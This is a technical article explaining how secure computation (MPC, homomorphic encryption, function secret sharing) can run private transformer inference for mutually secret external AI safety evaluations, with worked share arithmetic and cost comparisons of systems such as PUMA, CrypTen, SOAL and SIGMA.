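# Long Text Generation and Interactive AI Evaluation under Secure Computation

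## What a secure evaluation has to compute

Secure computation is a family of cryptographic methods by which two or more parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Since about 2022 cryptographers have adapted these methods to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, usually with a hospital or a bank in mind that wants to question a model without exposing its records. An outside safety test of an AI model poses much the same problem. The evaluator holds secret test prompts. The model owner, typically the company that built the model, holds secret weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. The evaluator needs the model's answers to the prompts, and neither side wants to hand over its secret to get them. (Most papers call the evaluator the client and the model owner the server.)

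### Two parties, two secrets

A prompt that reaches the model owner's servers in readable form can end up in later training data, and a good score may then reflect memory more than ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models. Prompts about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. Concern about exposing prompts already limits what evaluators run. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives it as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was scored on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark rather than the fully private set.

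Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. Weights and test sets are the obvious secrets, but the parties may also disagree over logits, the scores that the model computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary before it picks the next token. An evaluator who sees logits needs fewer repeated runs for a statistically firm result, but an owner may fear that they reveal details of the architecture. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand whether the evaluator receives logits, finished text or only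 a score.

*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) gives the standard cryptographic definition of a private protocol. The client gets the correct output M(x) for its input x, the server learns nothing about x, and the client learns nothing about the model M beyond what M(x) implies. In an evaluation, the evaluator is the client and the model's owner is the server, so the evaluator gets the model's answers and the owner learns nothing, not even the score. The evaluator can then mark the answers on its own machines. This is enough for the basic calculation in *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, where the model runs on every input and each output is checked against a label.

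*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 published systems, of which 49 protect both the input and the model's weights. In practice the guarantee is a little weaker because architecture, matrix dimensions and sequence length usually stay visible. The model owner can therefore see how long each secret prompt is, and often how long the answer is.

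Trask and colleagues have run a mutually secret test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They put both secrets inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its own memory. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial between the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that also used an enclave, but with the public model GPT-2 and a public biology data set in place of the secrets. Secure computation would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but it would add a great deal of arithmetic and network traffic. Where that extra work occurs depends on how a transformer produces text.

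### How a transformer writes an answer

A language model generates one token at a time. It begins with the prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and stacks these vectors into a matrix X with one row per token. It then passes X through a series of similar layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. A large model has tens of these layers.

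The attention block multiplies X by three weight matrices to get the queries Q = XW_Q, the keys K = XW_K and the values V = XW_V. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ holds a relevance score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns every row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the product with V mixes the value vectors in those proportions. In text generation a mask also stops each token from drawing on later ones. The feed-forward block handles each token separately, as W₂ · GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where GELU is a smooth bend applied to every number.

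For secure computation, the important distinction in these formulas is between operations that consist entirely of additions and multiplications and those that don't. The products with weight matrices, the product QKᵀ and the product with V are of the first kind. The literature calls the rest the nonlinear layers. Softmax divides exp(x_i) by the sum of all the exp(x_j), GELU (many newer models use a similar function, SiLU) contains the Gaussian error function, and layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, needs a reciprocal square root. On ordinary hardware the matrix products take most of the time, but Das and colleagues point out that under cryptography the nonlinear layers do.

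The matrix products also differ in whose secrets they involve. XW_Q multiplies data from the evaluator by the owner's weights. QKᵀ multiplies two matrices that each depend on both parties' secrets, and neither party may see either matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix product turns the final token's vector into logits. The usual procedure, described in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026), divides the logits by a temperature (a low one makes the output more predictable), applies softmax to get probabilities, and draws a token. That token becomes the next input, and the model runs again to produce the one after it. Each run is called a decoding step. The new token must first be turned into a vector, and Lim and colleagues note that existing work on private inference lets the client do this on its own device. The client therefore needs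 the table of vectors, which is itself a matrix of weights.

A decoding step need not start from scratch. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. At step t it computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t for the newest token alone, and then

o_t = softmax(q_t [k_1, …, k_t]ᵀ / √d) [v_1, …, v_t].

With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 2,000, the layers process about 2,500 token vectors if they use the cache. Without it, every step would reprocess the entire text so far, for a total of about three million. Under secure computation, the cache has to stay hidden from both parties throughout generation.

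### Shares, ciphertexts and protocols that use both

In multiparty computation (MPC), the parties exchange messages while computing on secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that reveal a value only when combined. For example, to share the number 42 modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, the evaluator draws a random number, say 87, sends it to the owner and keeps 55, because 87 + 55 = 142, which reduces to 42. The owner learns nothing about the secret from 87, which is equally likely whatever the secret is. Suppose the parties also share 17, with the owner holding 64 and the evaluator 53. To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares. The owner gets 87 + 64 = 151, which reduces to 51, and the evaluator gets 55 + 53 = 108, which reduces to 8. These new shares add up to 59, which is 42 + 17. The parties exchange no messages to do this addition.

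Multiplication does need messages, since (87 + 55) × (64 + 53) contains the terms 87 × 53 and 55 × 64, which mix numbers from both sides. A common remedy is the Beaver triple: random numbers a, b and c with ab = c, which the parties obtain in shared form before the real work starts. Say a = 5, b = 8 and c = 40, though neither party knows this. The parties reveal 42 − a = 37 and 17 − b = 9, which give nothing away because a and b are random. They then use the identity

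xy = c + 37b + 9a + 37 × 9

and indeed 40 + 296 + 45 + 333 = 714 = 42 × 17, or 14 modulo 100. Everything on the right is an addition or a multiplication by a number both sides know, so each party finishes alone after a single exchange. The same trick works for whole matrices.

Functions such as softmax take more work to compute securely. The parties can use garbled circuits, in which one party scrambles a Boolean circuit and the other evaluates it, or a series of smaller protocols that usually take several rounds. A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue.

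Accounts of what MPC does well differ because they make different comparisons. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) compares operations within MPC, and treats linear operations on shares as adding almost no overhead and nonlinear ones as adding most of it. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse*, compare MPC with computation under encryption, and describe MPC as efficient for nonlinear functions and unsuitable for large matrix products. A matrix product on shares takes few rounds, but its traffic grows with the matrices. A softmax on shares takes many rounds but is still more efficient and more exact than the same softmax under encryption.

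Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows additions and multiplications on data that stays encrypted. The evaluator encrypts its vectors under its own key and sends them to the owner, who multiplies them by its weights without being able to read them. The parties don't need to communicate during the multiplication, so HE suits matrix products well. Nonlinear functions must first be approximated by polynomials. One approximation from Lim and colleagues replaces eˣ with (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings. At x = −1 it gives 0.3664, while the true value is 0.3679. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget in the ciphertext. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can renew that budget through a slow operation called bootstrapping, so it can run a computation of any length.

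A hybrid protocol uses HE for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear layers. After computing an encrypted product Wx, the owner subtracts a random number r under encryption and sends the result to the evaluator. Without this mask, an evaluator with enough pairs of x and Wx could solve for W. The evaluator decrypts Wx − r and the owner keeps r, so the two hold additive shares of Wx that they can use in MPC. After the softmax or GELU, the evaluator encrypts its share and sends it back, and the owner adds its own share before computing the next matrix product. This exchange happens several times in every layer.

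Even with this division of labour, the nonlinear layers still take much of the running time. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an MPC baseline in which they took more than 85% of it and an HE-based system in which they took around 60%. Which function is the biggest problem depends on the tool. According to Das and colleagues, GELU adds the most traffic under MPC but is fairly easy to handle as a polynomial under HE, where the inverse square root in layer normalization causes the most difficulty.

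*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) argues for FHE and objects that MPC needs many rounds of communication with the client and assumes that the computing parties do not collude. The first objection applies fully to an evaluation. The second matters less when the evaluator and the owner are the only two parties, since each would only be giving away its own secret. But it applies fully to the faster protocols that add a third party as a helper, because a helper that colludes with the owner can expose the prompts.

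### One forward pass and a long answer

Much of this literature measures a single forward pass, one trip through all the layers. One pass is enough to sort a document into categories, or to run a multiple-choice test where the evaluator needs only the scores for the letters A to D after the prefill. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 21 were tested only on encoders, which read a fixed input once and generate no text. Zhang and colleagues report that several earlier systems that handle generative models stop at one output token, which is closer to running a prefill than to writing text.

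A long answer, such as a laboratory plan or a program, might run to 2,000 tokens, which takes one prefill and about 2,000 decoding steps. The steps must run in sequence, even with more machines, because each takes the previous token as its input. If a secure step took one minute, the answer would take about 33 hours. A hybrid protocol also has to wait within each step, because every nonlinear operation needs at least one round of communication. A model with 32 layers and four nonlinear operations per layer performs 128 of them for each token, or about 256,000 for the answer.

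Multiplying a published figure for one forward pass by 2,000 gives only a rough estimate, which may be too high or too low. A decoding step should take less computation than a prefill because it handles one token instead of hundreds, but methods that pack many tokens into large ciphertexts lose much of their efficiency when only one token arrives. Later decoding steps also attend to a longer cache. Published figures often leave out choosing the next token, which the protocol has to do 2,000 times without exposing the scores.

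Some systems batch many independent prompts into the same ciphertext and report the time per prompt. Lim and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption for ordinary users, who would have to share a key or send many queries at the same moment. An evaluator with several hundred prompts and one key already meets this assumption. Batching lets the whole test finish sooner, but each answer still takes 2,000 steps.

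### The semi-honest assumption

Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Only four protect against malicious parties, who may deviate from the protocol in any way, and this protection adds substantial overhead. The threat model of the other three is unclear.

A semi-honest protocol assumes that every party follows it. That is fairly safe when a bank queries a model, since the provider gains little by computing the wrong answer, but a model owner under evaluation has more to gain. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could swap model versions, so that the one tested differs from the one customers get. A semi-honest protocol assumes this won't happen and does nothing to detect it. It would still hide the prompts if the owner supplied the weights of a better-behaved model. Zhang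 and colleagues leave integrity and malicious behaviour outside their system and point to established techniques that could be added. Until someone adds them, the evaluator needs another reason, such as a contract or an inspection, to believe that the weights in the protocol are those of the model it meant to test.

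## Time and traffic for one secure token

The time for one token under an interactive protocol depends on how many rounds of messages each layer takes, how large the messages are, and how fast the parties compute in between. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first run of a seven-billion-parameter model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, under MPC. The paper also gives its nonlinear functions step by step, which makes the protocol convenient to follow through a layer.

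### One layer, message by message

PUMA has three computing parties. In an evaluation, these could be the model owner, the evaluator and an outside organisation. The parties split every secret number into three random-looking pieces, and each holds two. Two pieces reveal nothing about the number, but any two parties together hold all three, so the outside organisation must not collude with the owner.

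This duplication lets the parties multiply two numbers in one round, with each party sending one number. Suppose the numbers are again 42 and 17 modulo 100, split into 20 + 35 + 87 and 5 + 30 + 82. The owner holds the first and second piece of each number, the evaluator the second and third, and the helper the third and first. Multiplying out the two sums gives nine products, and each party can compute three of them from the pieces it already has. The owner gets 20 × 5 + 35 × 5 + 20 × 30 = 875, or 75 modulo 100. The evaluator gets 6,530, or 30, and the helper gets 9,209, or 9. These add up to 114, or 14, which is 42 × 17 modulo 100. Each party then masks its result with a random number (the three masks cancel out) and sends it to one neighbour, so that each party again holds two of the three pieces.

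A layer of LLaMA-7B starts by normalizing the newest token's vector, which has 4,096 entries. The parties square all the entries in one round and add the squares without communicating. They then compute the inverse square root of the sum over several rounds and multiply every entry by the result. The feed-forward block starts with the same kind of normalization.

The parties then multiply the token's vector by the weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. Each entry of the output is a sum of 4,096 products, which the parties can add up before they send anything. Each party therefore sends only one 8-byte number per entry, or about 33 kilobytes for the whole query vector, although it has to compute with all 17 million weights in the matrix. PUMA stores fractions as whole numbers by multiplying them by 2^18, so 1.5 becomes 393,216. The product of two such numbers is scaled by 2^36, so the parties run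 another small protocol, called truncation, to remove the extra factor of 2^18.

PUMA computes the attention scores with the same multiplication protocol, since it treats shared weights and shared prompt data alike. LLaMA-7B divides each vector among 32 attention heads, which apply the attention formula in parallel. With 500 tokens in the cache, each head computes 500 scores and takes a softmax over them.

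The parties first find the largest score, usually through a knockout tournament of secure comparisons. For 500 scores this takes nine levels, and each level has to wait for the one before. The parties subtract the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, then approximate eˣ by the same repeated squaring that Lim and colleagues use, with five squarings instead of seven. One more comparison per score sets the result to zero for anything below −14. The parties add up the exponentials without exchanging messages, compute one reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by it. Dong and colleagues chose this order because it replaces 500 secure divisions with one reciprocal and 500 multiplications, which take much less time and traffic.

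After the product with the value vectors and a few more matrix products, the feed-forward block expands the vector to 11,008 numbers and applies the activation function to each. Dong and colleagues approximate GELU in pieces. The function is almost exactly 0 below −4 and almost exactly x above 3, and in between they fit two polynomials, one of degree three and one of degree six. The parties compare each number with the boundaries to get secret bits that mark which piece applies. They then compute every piece for every number and multiply each piece by its bit. They can't skip the pieces that don't apply, because the choice would reveal roughly how large the number is. The same method works for SiLU, which LLaMA uses, with other coefficients.

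The parties process all 11,008 activations in the same messages, so a wider layer adds bytes but hardly any rounds, while each extra layer adds both. This matters for long answers because a decoding step sends much less data than the prefill but needs about as many rounds.

Before the first layer, PUMA's parties must also look up the token's vector under MPC. They do this by comparing the hidden token number with every entry in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries for LLaMA-7B. Dong and colleagues chose this method so that standard models run without changes. An evaluator knows its own tokens and could do the comparison itself, as the client does in MPCFormer, an earlier three-party system.

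### The cost formula

The time for a pass through the model is roughly

time = local computation + bytes ÷ bandwidth + rounds × one-way delay.

Local computation is the time each party spends working on its own shares or ciphertexts, and a faster processor shortens it. The second term is the time it takes to send the data over the connection. Bandwidth is usually given in bits per second, so a gigabyte (8 gigabits) takes 1.6 seconds at 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). The third term is the time messages spend in transit, which more bandwidth does not shorten. Papers usually give the round-trip time, or ping, which is twice the one-way delay. The formula slightly overstates the total time when the software computes and sends data simultaneously.

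Dong and colleagues timed PUMA on GPT-2 Base (117 million parameters) over a connection of about 5 Gbps with a round trip of 1 millisecond (ms). Producing one token took 11.1 seconds and 1.88 GB of traffic for an input of 16 tokens, 15.5 seconds and 3.78 GB for 32 tokens, and 24.9 seconds and 7.82 GB for 64. Each further input token added about 0.12 GB and a little under 0.3 seconds. Sending 0.12 GB over one link takes 0.19 seconds, so the connection may account for up to two thirds of the added time (less if the three parties' links carry the traffic in parallel). A straight line through the first two measurements leaves about 6.6 seconds that don't depend on input length, which include waiting for communication rounds and any start-up work.

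For LLaMA-7B, by contrast, almost all of the time must be local computation, because the processors have to work through seven billion weights for every pass. Dong and colleagues give the bandwidth as "20GB" and the round trip as 0.1 ms. Whether that means gigabits or gigabytes per second, sending the 1.794 GB for an eight-token input takes less than a second of the 200-second run, and even 100,000 rounds would add only five seconds. Interaction is therefore not the bottleneck on a very fast link with ordinary processors, although Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* that it is for most MPC protocols.

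The number of rounds matters more as network delay grows. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, describes a secure three-party comparison that takes 18 rounds and 760 bits for a 32-bit number. By the paper's count, that is 1.6 times fewer rounds than Falcon, an earlier system with the same protection against malicious parties. If a protocol used this comparison for the nine-level tournament above, finding the maximum would take 162 rounds per layer, or 5,184 rounds for the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B. At a one-way delay of 0.05 ms, those rounds alone would take a quarter of a second per token. At 5 ms, they would take 26 seconds per token, or more than 14 hours for a 2,000-token answer.

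### What the measurements show

Two-party protocols need no helper but require more cryptographic work. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a hybrid protocol of this kind in *BumbleBee* and report 80 to 90% less traffic for matrix products and 80 to 95% less for activation functions than earlier techniques. *BumbleBee* still takes about eight minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors.

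A third arrangement has two computing parties and a dealer they both trust, who gives them correlated randomness beforehand and takes no further part. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) measured CrypTen, an MPC library from researchers at Meta, in this setting on two A100 graphics processors (GPUs). They also measured SIGMA, which uses much more prepared randomness, and their own system, SOAL. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on another system with prepared randomness, includes a rerun of BumbleBee on GPT-2.

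All the systems in the table assume semi-honest parties, and each row is for one output token unless otherwise noted. A dash means no figure accompanies the timing.

| System and source | Model | Parties and trust | Hardware | Network (delay is round trip) | Input tokens | Seconds | GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 3, no two collude | 3 CPU servers, 128 threads each | "20GB", 0.1 ms | 4 | 122 | 0.907 |
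| PUMA, same test | LLaMA-7B | 3, no two collude | same | same | 8 | 200 | 1.794 |
| PUMA, same test, 2 output tokens | LLaMA-7B | 3, no two collude | same | same | 8 | 365 | 3.857 |
| PUMA, Dong and colleagues | GPT-2 Base, 117M | 3, no two collude | 3 CPU servers, 32 vCPUs each | 5 Gbps, 1 ms | 32 | 15.5 | 3.77 |
| *BumbleBee* | LLaMA-7B | 2 | CPUs | – | – | about 480 | – |
| BumbleBee, rerun in *FuseFSS* | GPT-2 | 2 | CPUs | – | 128 | 287 | – |
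| CrypTen, Zhao and Fang | Llama-2-7B | 2 and a trusted dealer | 2 A100 GPUs | 10 GB/s | 64 | 170 | – |
| CrypTen, Zhao and Fang | Llama-2-7B | 2 and a trusted dealer | 2 A100 GPUs | 10 GB/s | 512 | 429 | 702 |
| SOAL, Zhao and Fang | Llama-2-7B | 2 and a trusted dealer | 2 A100 GPUs | 10 GB/s | 512 | 194 | 261 |
| SIGMA, Zhao and Fang | GPT-2 | 2 and a trusted dealer | 2 A100 GPUs | 10 GB/s | 128 | 1.9 | 0.82, plus 14.3 of keys |
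| Projection, Rathee and colleagues | 7B | 2 and a trusted dealer | – | – | 1,024 | about 390 | 240 |

The last row is an estimate. Rathee and colleagues start from SIGMA's published figures for a model with 137 million parameters and 1,024 input tokens, which are 23 seconds and 15.9 GB for the first token. They expect around 6.5 minutes and 240 GB for a model with seven billion parameters. Zhao and Fang later confirmed the starting figures, measuring 25 seconds and 15.9 GB for SIGMA on GPT-2 at the same input length. The 7B estimate is 17 times the time and 15 times the traffic, for 51 times as many weights. That is plausible if the nonlinear layers account for most of the time and traffic, because their work grows with the number of layers times the vector length, which increases about 14-fold from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B. But the estimate allows little for the matrix products, whose work grows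 with the number of weights.

CrypTen generated 702 GB of traffic for a 512-token input. Softmax took 200 seconds and 375 GB, activation 87 seconds and 169 GB, and normalization 28 seconds and 12 GB. Together they made up nearly three quarters of the time and four fifths of the traffic. Softmax takes so much time and traffic partly because a prefill needs a separate softmax for every token in every head, each with its own search for the maximum.

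Zhao and Fang found a way to avoid that search. They noticed that the extreme values inside a language model tend to appear at a few tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, the full stop or the line break. SOAL puts these tokens in front of every prompt to keep the extremes at known positions. In over 90% of cases the largest score is then at one of four places in the row, and the parties compare only those. This takes the same amount of work for any length of input, and softmax falls from 200 seconds and 375 GB to 27 seconds and 32 GB. The total time falls by a little more than half. An evaluator would have to accept a small change to every prompt. Zhao and Fang's benchmark scores for Llama-2-7B hardly moved, but an evaluator would want to confirm this for its own test.

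Fully homomorphic encryption also takes minutes for models of this size. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* cites a run of Llama-3-8B with 128 input tokens that took 134 seconds on eight B200 GPUs.

### Why the rows don't compare

Most pairs of rows differ in several ways at once, so the systems can't be ranked by the seconds column alone. PUMA took 200 seconds and CrypTen took 170, but PUMA handled eight tokens on CPUs with three parties, while CrypTen handled 64 on GPUs with two parties and a dealer. These two times are not enough to separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the hardware.

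Some of the timings are also incomplete because they cover only the online phase. SIGMA's 1.9 seconds start after each party has received its share of the keys. Cheng and colleagues claim that Mosformer, which protects against one malicious party, is 1.2 to 9 times faster online than several semi-honest systems, but Mosformer moves the resource-intensive generation of keys to an offline phase. A fair comparison would include that phase, or at least the time to deliver its output.

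In the *FuseFSS* tests, BumbleBee took 287 seconds for GPT-2 with 128 tokens. The same software took 40.6 seconds to run GPT-2 on a GPU without cryptography, which normally takes a fraction of a second. Part of the secure figure is therefore probably start-up work, such as compiling the program, which an evaluator would do once and not for each token. An attempt to run BumbleBee on the GPU failed during compilation. *FuseFSS* describes these results as best-effort and says that a like-for-like GPU comparison with BOLT, another two-party system, isn't currently possible.

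A reported time can be for a model that no longer works. Dong and colleagues compare PUMA with MPCFormer, which replaces layer normalization with the simpler batch normalization. When they made the same replacement in an ordinary, unencrypted language model, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing. MPCFormer's reported times are real, but a standard model changed in this way would not give usable answers. CrypTen has a milder version of this problem. Its default setting for the inverse square root is accurate only for inputs between 0.1 and about 146, and Zhao and Fang found that the real inputs always go beyond that range. They raised the number of refinement steps from 3 to 11 for precision and replaced a truncation method that has a known security flaw. A timing of unmodified CrypTen would therefore be for a somewhat different computation.

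Researchers often choose the network conditions too. *Nimbus* (2024), a paper on a two-party system, used software to simulate a fast connection of 3 Gbps with a 1 ms ping and a slower one of 400 megabits per second (Mbps) with a 10 ms ping. PUMA's 3.77 GB for GPT-2 would take about 6 seconds to send at 5 Gbps, 10 seconds at 3 Gbps and 75 seconds at 400 Mbps. The same code can therefore look several times slower in one paper than in another. Results also differ when researchers reimplement a system. The Nimbus team compared its system with Iron, among others, but had to write its own version of Iron because the code wasn't public.

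The safest comparisons are between systems that the same team ran on the same machines, as Zhao and Fang did with CrypTen and SOAL. For other comparisons, it is better to estimate the time from the bytes and rounds, using the bandwidth and delay of the planned connection. However, both Dong et al. and Zhao and Fang report gigabytes and seconds but not the number of rounds for a full pass.

### The second token

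Only one row in the table covers more than one output token. With an eight-token input, PUMA took 200.5 seconds and 1.794 GB of traffic to generate one token, and 364.5 seconds and 3.857 GB to generate two. The second token therefore added 164 seconds and 2.063 GB, less time but more traffic than the first. With a key-value cache, it should have added only a fraction of that time and traffic.

The traffic suggests that PUMA reprocesses the whole sequence to generate the second output token instead of using a cache. PUMA sends 0.227 GB per input token for a four-token input and 0.224 GB per input token for an eight-token input. With the eight-token input, reprocessing those tokens and the first output token should add about nine times that amount, or 2.03 GB. The measured increase is 2.063 GB, whereas a cache should bring it closer to 0.23 GB.

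Dong and colleagues don't mention a cache in the paper. SecretFlow's *GPT-2 Secure inference with Puma*, a tutorial for the framework that PUMA runs on, doesn't use one either. Its code runs the model on the whole text, appends the most likely next token, and repeats. The tutorial is for GPT-2, so it doesn't prove that the LLaMA-7B test worked the same way, but together with the traffic figures it makes reprocessing the whole text by far the most likely explanation.

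The timings fit too. Going from four to eight input tokens added 78.5 seconds, or 19.6 seconds per token. The second output token took 164 seconds, or 18.2 seconds for each of nine tokens. Extrapolating the two single-token runs back to zero input tokens gives a fixed time of about 44 seconds, which the second pass doesn't seem to have repeated. This is probably start-up work, which would also explain why the second token took less time than the first.

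At roughly 19 seconds per processed token, the previous section's example of a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer would be impractical. Without a cache, processing its three million token vectors would take around 660 days and 680 TB of traffic. With a cache, only 2,500 vectors would need processing, which would take 13 hours and less than 600 GB. The second estimate assumes that a token processed alone takes no more time or traffic than a token processed with seven others, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

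Increasing the input eightfold, from 64 to 512 tokens, multiplied CrypTen's time by only 2.5. A straight line through the two measurements gives about 0.6 seconds for each extra token and a fixed time of more than 130 seconds. Two points are weak evidence for a line, but the breakdown of the 512-token run is consistent with it. Everything except the nonlinear layers takes 114 seconds and 146 GB of traffic. These amounts are almost exactly the same for SOAL, which changes only the nonlinear layers.

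Much of this remainder may come from sending the weights. To multiply with Beaver triples, the two parties have to reveal a masked copy of each weight matrix. If each party sends 8 bytes per weight, the traffic for Llama-2-7B is about 110 GB. Zhao and Fang also tested Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights. The same calculation gives about 750 GB for that model, close to the measured remainder of 770 GB. This match suggests that CrypTen sends the masked weights again on every pass, whether the pass handles 512 tokens or one. Since the weights don't change between tokens, the parties could send the masked copy once and reuse it, provided that the dealer prepares the randomness accordingly.

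Rathee and colleagues also found that, in the three-party and dealer settings, operations other than additions and multiplications account for over 88% of time and traffic when the input has 2,048 tokens, but multiplications dominate during decoding. In decoding, the parties multiply each weight matrix by a single vector, so they lose the efficiency of multiplying many rows at once. In BumbleBee, which computes matrix products under encryption, multiplications already take up to 95% of the time. A method that speeds up softmax, such as SOAL, may therefore help much less with the 2,000 decoding steps than with the prefill.

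Zhao and Fang's 2026 measurements for CrypTen, SOAL and SIGMA stop at the first output token, so they don't directly test later tokens. CryptoGen, the hybrid system that Zhang and colleagues published the same year, was designed for longer outputs and keeps an encrypted cache between steps.

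## Preparing randomness before the evaluation

Much of the work in a secure decoding step doesn't depend on the prompt, so the parties can do it days earlier if they know the model's architecture and the length of the text. This earlier stage, called preprocessing, produces correlated randomness. Each party gets random numbers that reveal nothing on their own but are mathematically related to the other parties' numbers. The evaluation itself, called the online phase, uses these numbers up. Preprocessing makes each token faster to generate during the evaluation, but a long answer needs a very large stock of correlated randomness, which someone has to produce.

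### One multiplication in two phases

The Beaver triple is the simplest form of correlated randomness. The first section used one, with a = 5, b = 8 and c = 40, to multiply 42 by 17 modulo 100. Working through that multiplication share by share shows which steps happen before the evaluation and which happen during it.

Before the evaluation, a dealer who knows nothing about 42 or 17 draws the triple a, b and c and splits each number into two shares. The owner gets 71, 20 and 93 as its shares of a, b and c, and the evaluator gets 34, 88 and 47.

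During the evaluation, the owner holds 87 and 64 as its shares of 42 and 17, and the evaluator holds 55 and 53. Each party subtracts its shares of a and b from these numbers. The owner gets 16 and 44, the evaluator gets 21 and 65, and they exchange the results in a single round. Both now know that 42 − a = 37 and 17 − b = 9. The owner computes 93 + 37 × 20 + 9 × 71 + 37 × 9 = 1,805, which is 5 modulo 100, and the evaluator computes 47 + 37 × 88 + 9 × 34 = 3,609, which is 9. These shares add up to 14, which matches 42 × 17 = 714 modulo 100. Without a dealer, the parties would need slower cryptography to make the triple, but they could still do that in advance.

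### A key for every comparison

Comparisons are harder to prepare because their result isn't a sum of products. The usual remedy is function secret sharing (FSS), which *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes as a way to hide a function, whereas ordinary secret sharing hides a value.

Suppose the parties hold shares of 42 and need a shared answer to whether it is below 50. The dealer has drawn a random mask, 83, and given each party a share of it. Each party adds its two shares, and together they reveal the total modulo 100, which is 25. They learn nothing about the 42 from this, because the mask could have been any number.

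The dealer knows the mask, so it can compute the answer for every total the parties might reveal. The answer is yes for 83 to 99 and for 0 to 32, and no for the rest. The dealer writes the answers as 100 bits and splits them into two random-looking lists, which differ only where the answer is yes. Each party reads entry 25 of its own list. The two bits differ, so together they encode a yes, but neither party can tell this from its own bit alone.

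For 64-bit numbers, such a list would have 2^64 entries. FSS replaces each list with a short key from which a party can compute any one entry. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction whose key for comparing n-bit numbers takes about (n − 8) × 129 + 254 bits, or 935 bytes per party for 64-bit numbers.

*CipherGPT*, by Hou, Liu and colleagues, describes a two-party system without a dealer. Its comparison sends up to 1.1 KB for a 64-bit number and takes six rounds. FSS still involves roughly a kilobyte of data per comparison, but the parties receive it beforehand and only have to reveal the masked number online.

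Each mask can hide only one value. If the parties also used 83 to mask the number 50, they would reveal 33 after having revealed 25, and both would know that the two secrets differ by 8. Anyone who knew one of the secrets could then work out the other. *FuseFSS* therefore uses a new mask for every number in the computation and new keys for every run. A rerun after a dropped connection needs new keys too, unless every value is the same as before. The parties can still keep one masked copy of the weights, because masking the same value twice with the same mask reveals nothing new.

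### What SIGMA and FuseFSS achieve

Gupta and colleagues' system SIGMA uses Beaver-style randomness for matrix products and FSS keys for nearly everything else. For GELU, it computes max(x, 0) and subtracts a small correction, which is zero outside the range from −4 to 4. The parties read the correction from a 256-entry table, again using a key. On GPUs, this takes five rounds.

Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-2 with 128 input tokens on the same A6000 GPUs under SIGMA and CrypTen. SIGMA took 1.51 seconds and 0.82 GB of online traffic, while CrypTen took 20.45 seconds and 8.34 GB. However, SIGMA also needs 14.29 GB of keys per party, so its total traffic is probably higher, though CrypTen's preprocessing traffic is unknown.

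| Model | Online time (s) | Online traffic (GB) | Key size (GB) | Key generation (s) | Key transfer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| BERT-base | 1.72 | 0.99 | 16.84 | 1.41 | 14.33 |
| BERT-large | 4.44 | 2.64 | 45.45 | 3.76 | 38.68 |
| GPT-2 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 14.29 | 1.25 | 12.16 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 7.19 | 4.03 | 76.19 | 6.20 | 64.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.09 | 12.07 | 255.41 | 20.13 | 217.37 |
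| Llama-2-13B | 37.59 | 18.90 | 419.01 | 40.57 | 356.61 |

The dealer makes the keys about as fast as the parties use them, but delivering them over a 9.4 Gbps connection takes nine times as long as the online phase for Llama-2-7B. The keys also slow the online phase. For BERT-large, moving them from main memory to the GPU takes half the running time.

SIGMA uses a separately designed protocol for each nonlinear function, and FuseFSS replaces these with one method. A compiler divides a function's input range into intervals and stores a polynomial for each. The parties reveal the masked input once, then use one key for the comparisons and another to get shares of the coefficients of the polynomial for the input's interval. Unlike PUMA's parties, they don't have to compute the polynomials for the other intervals.

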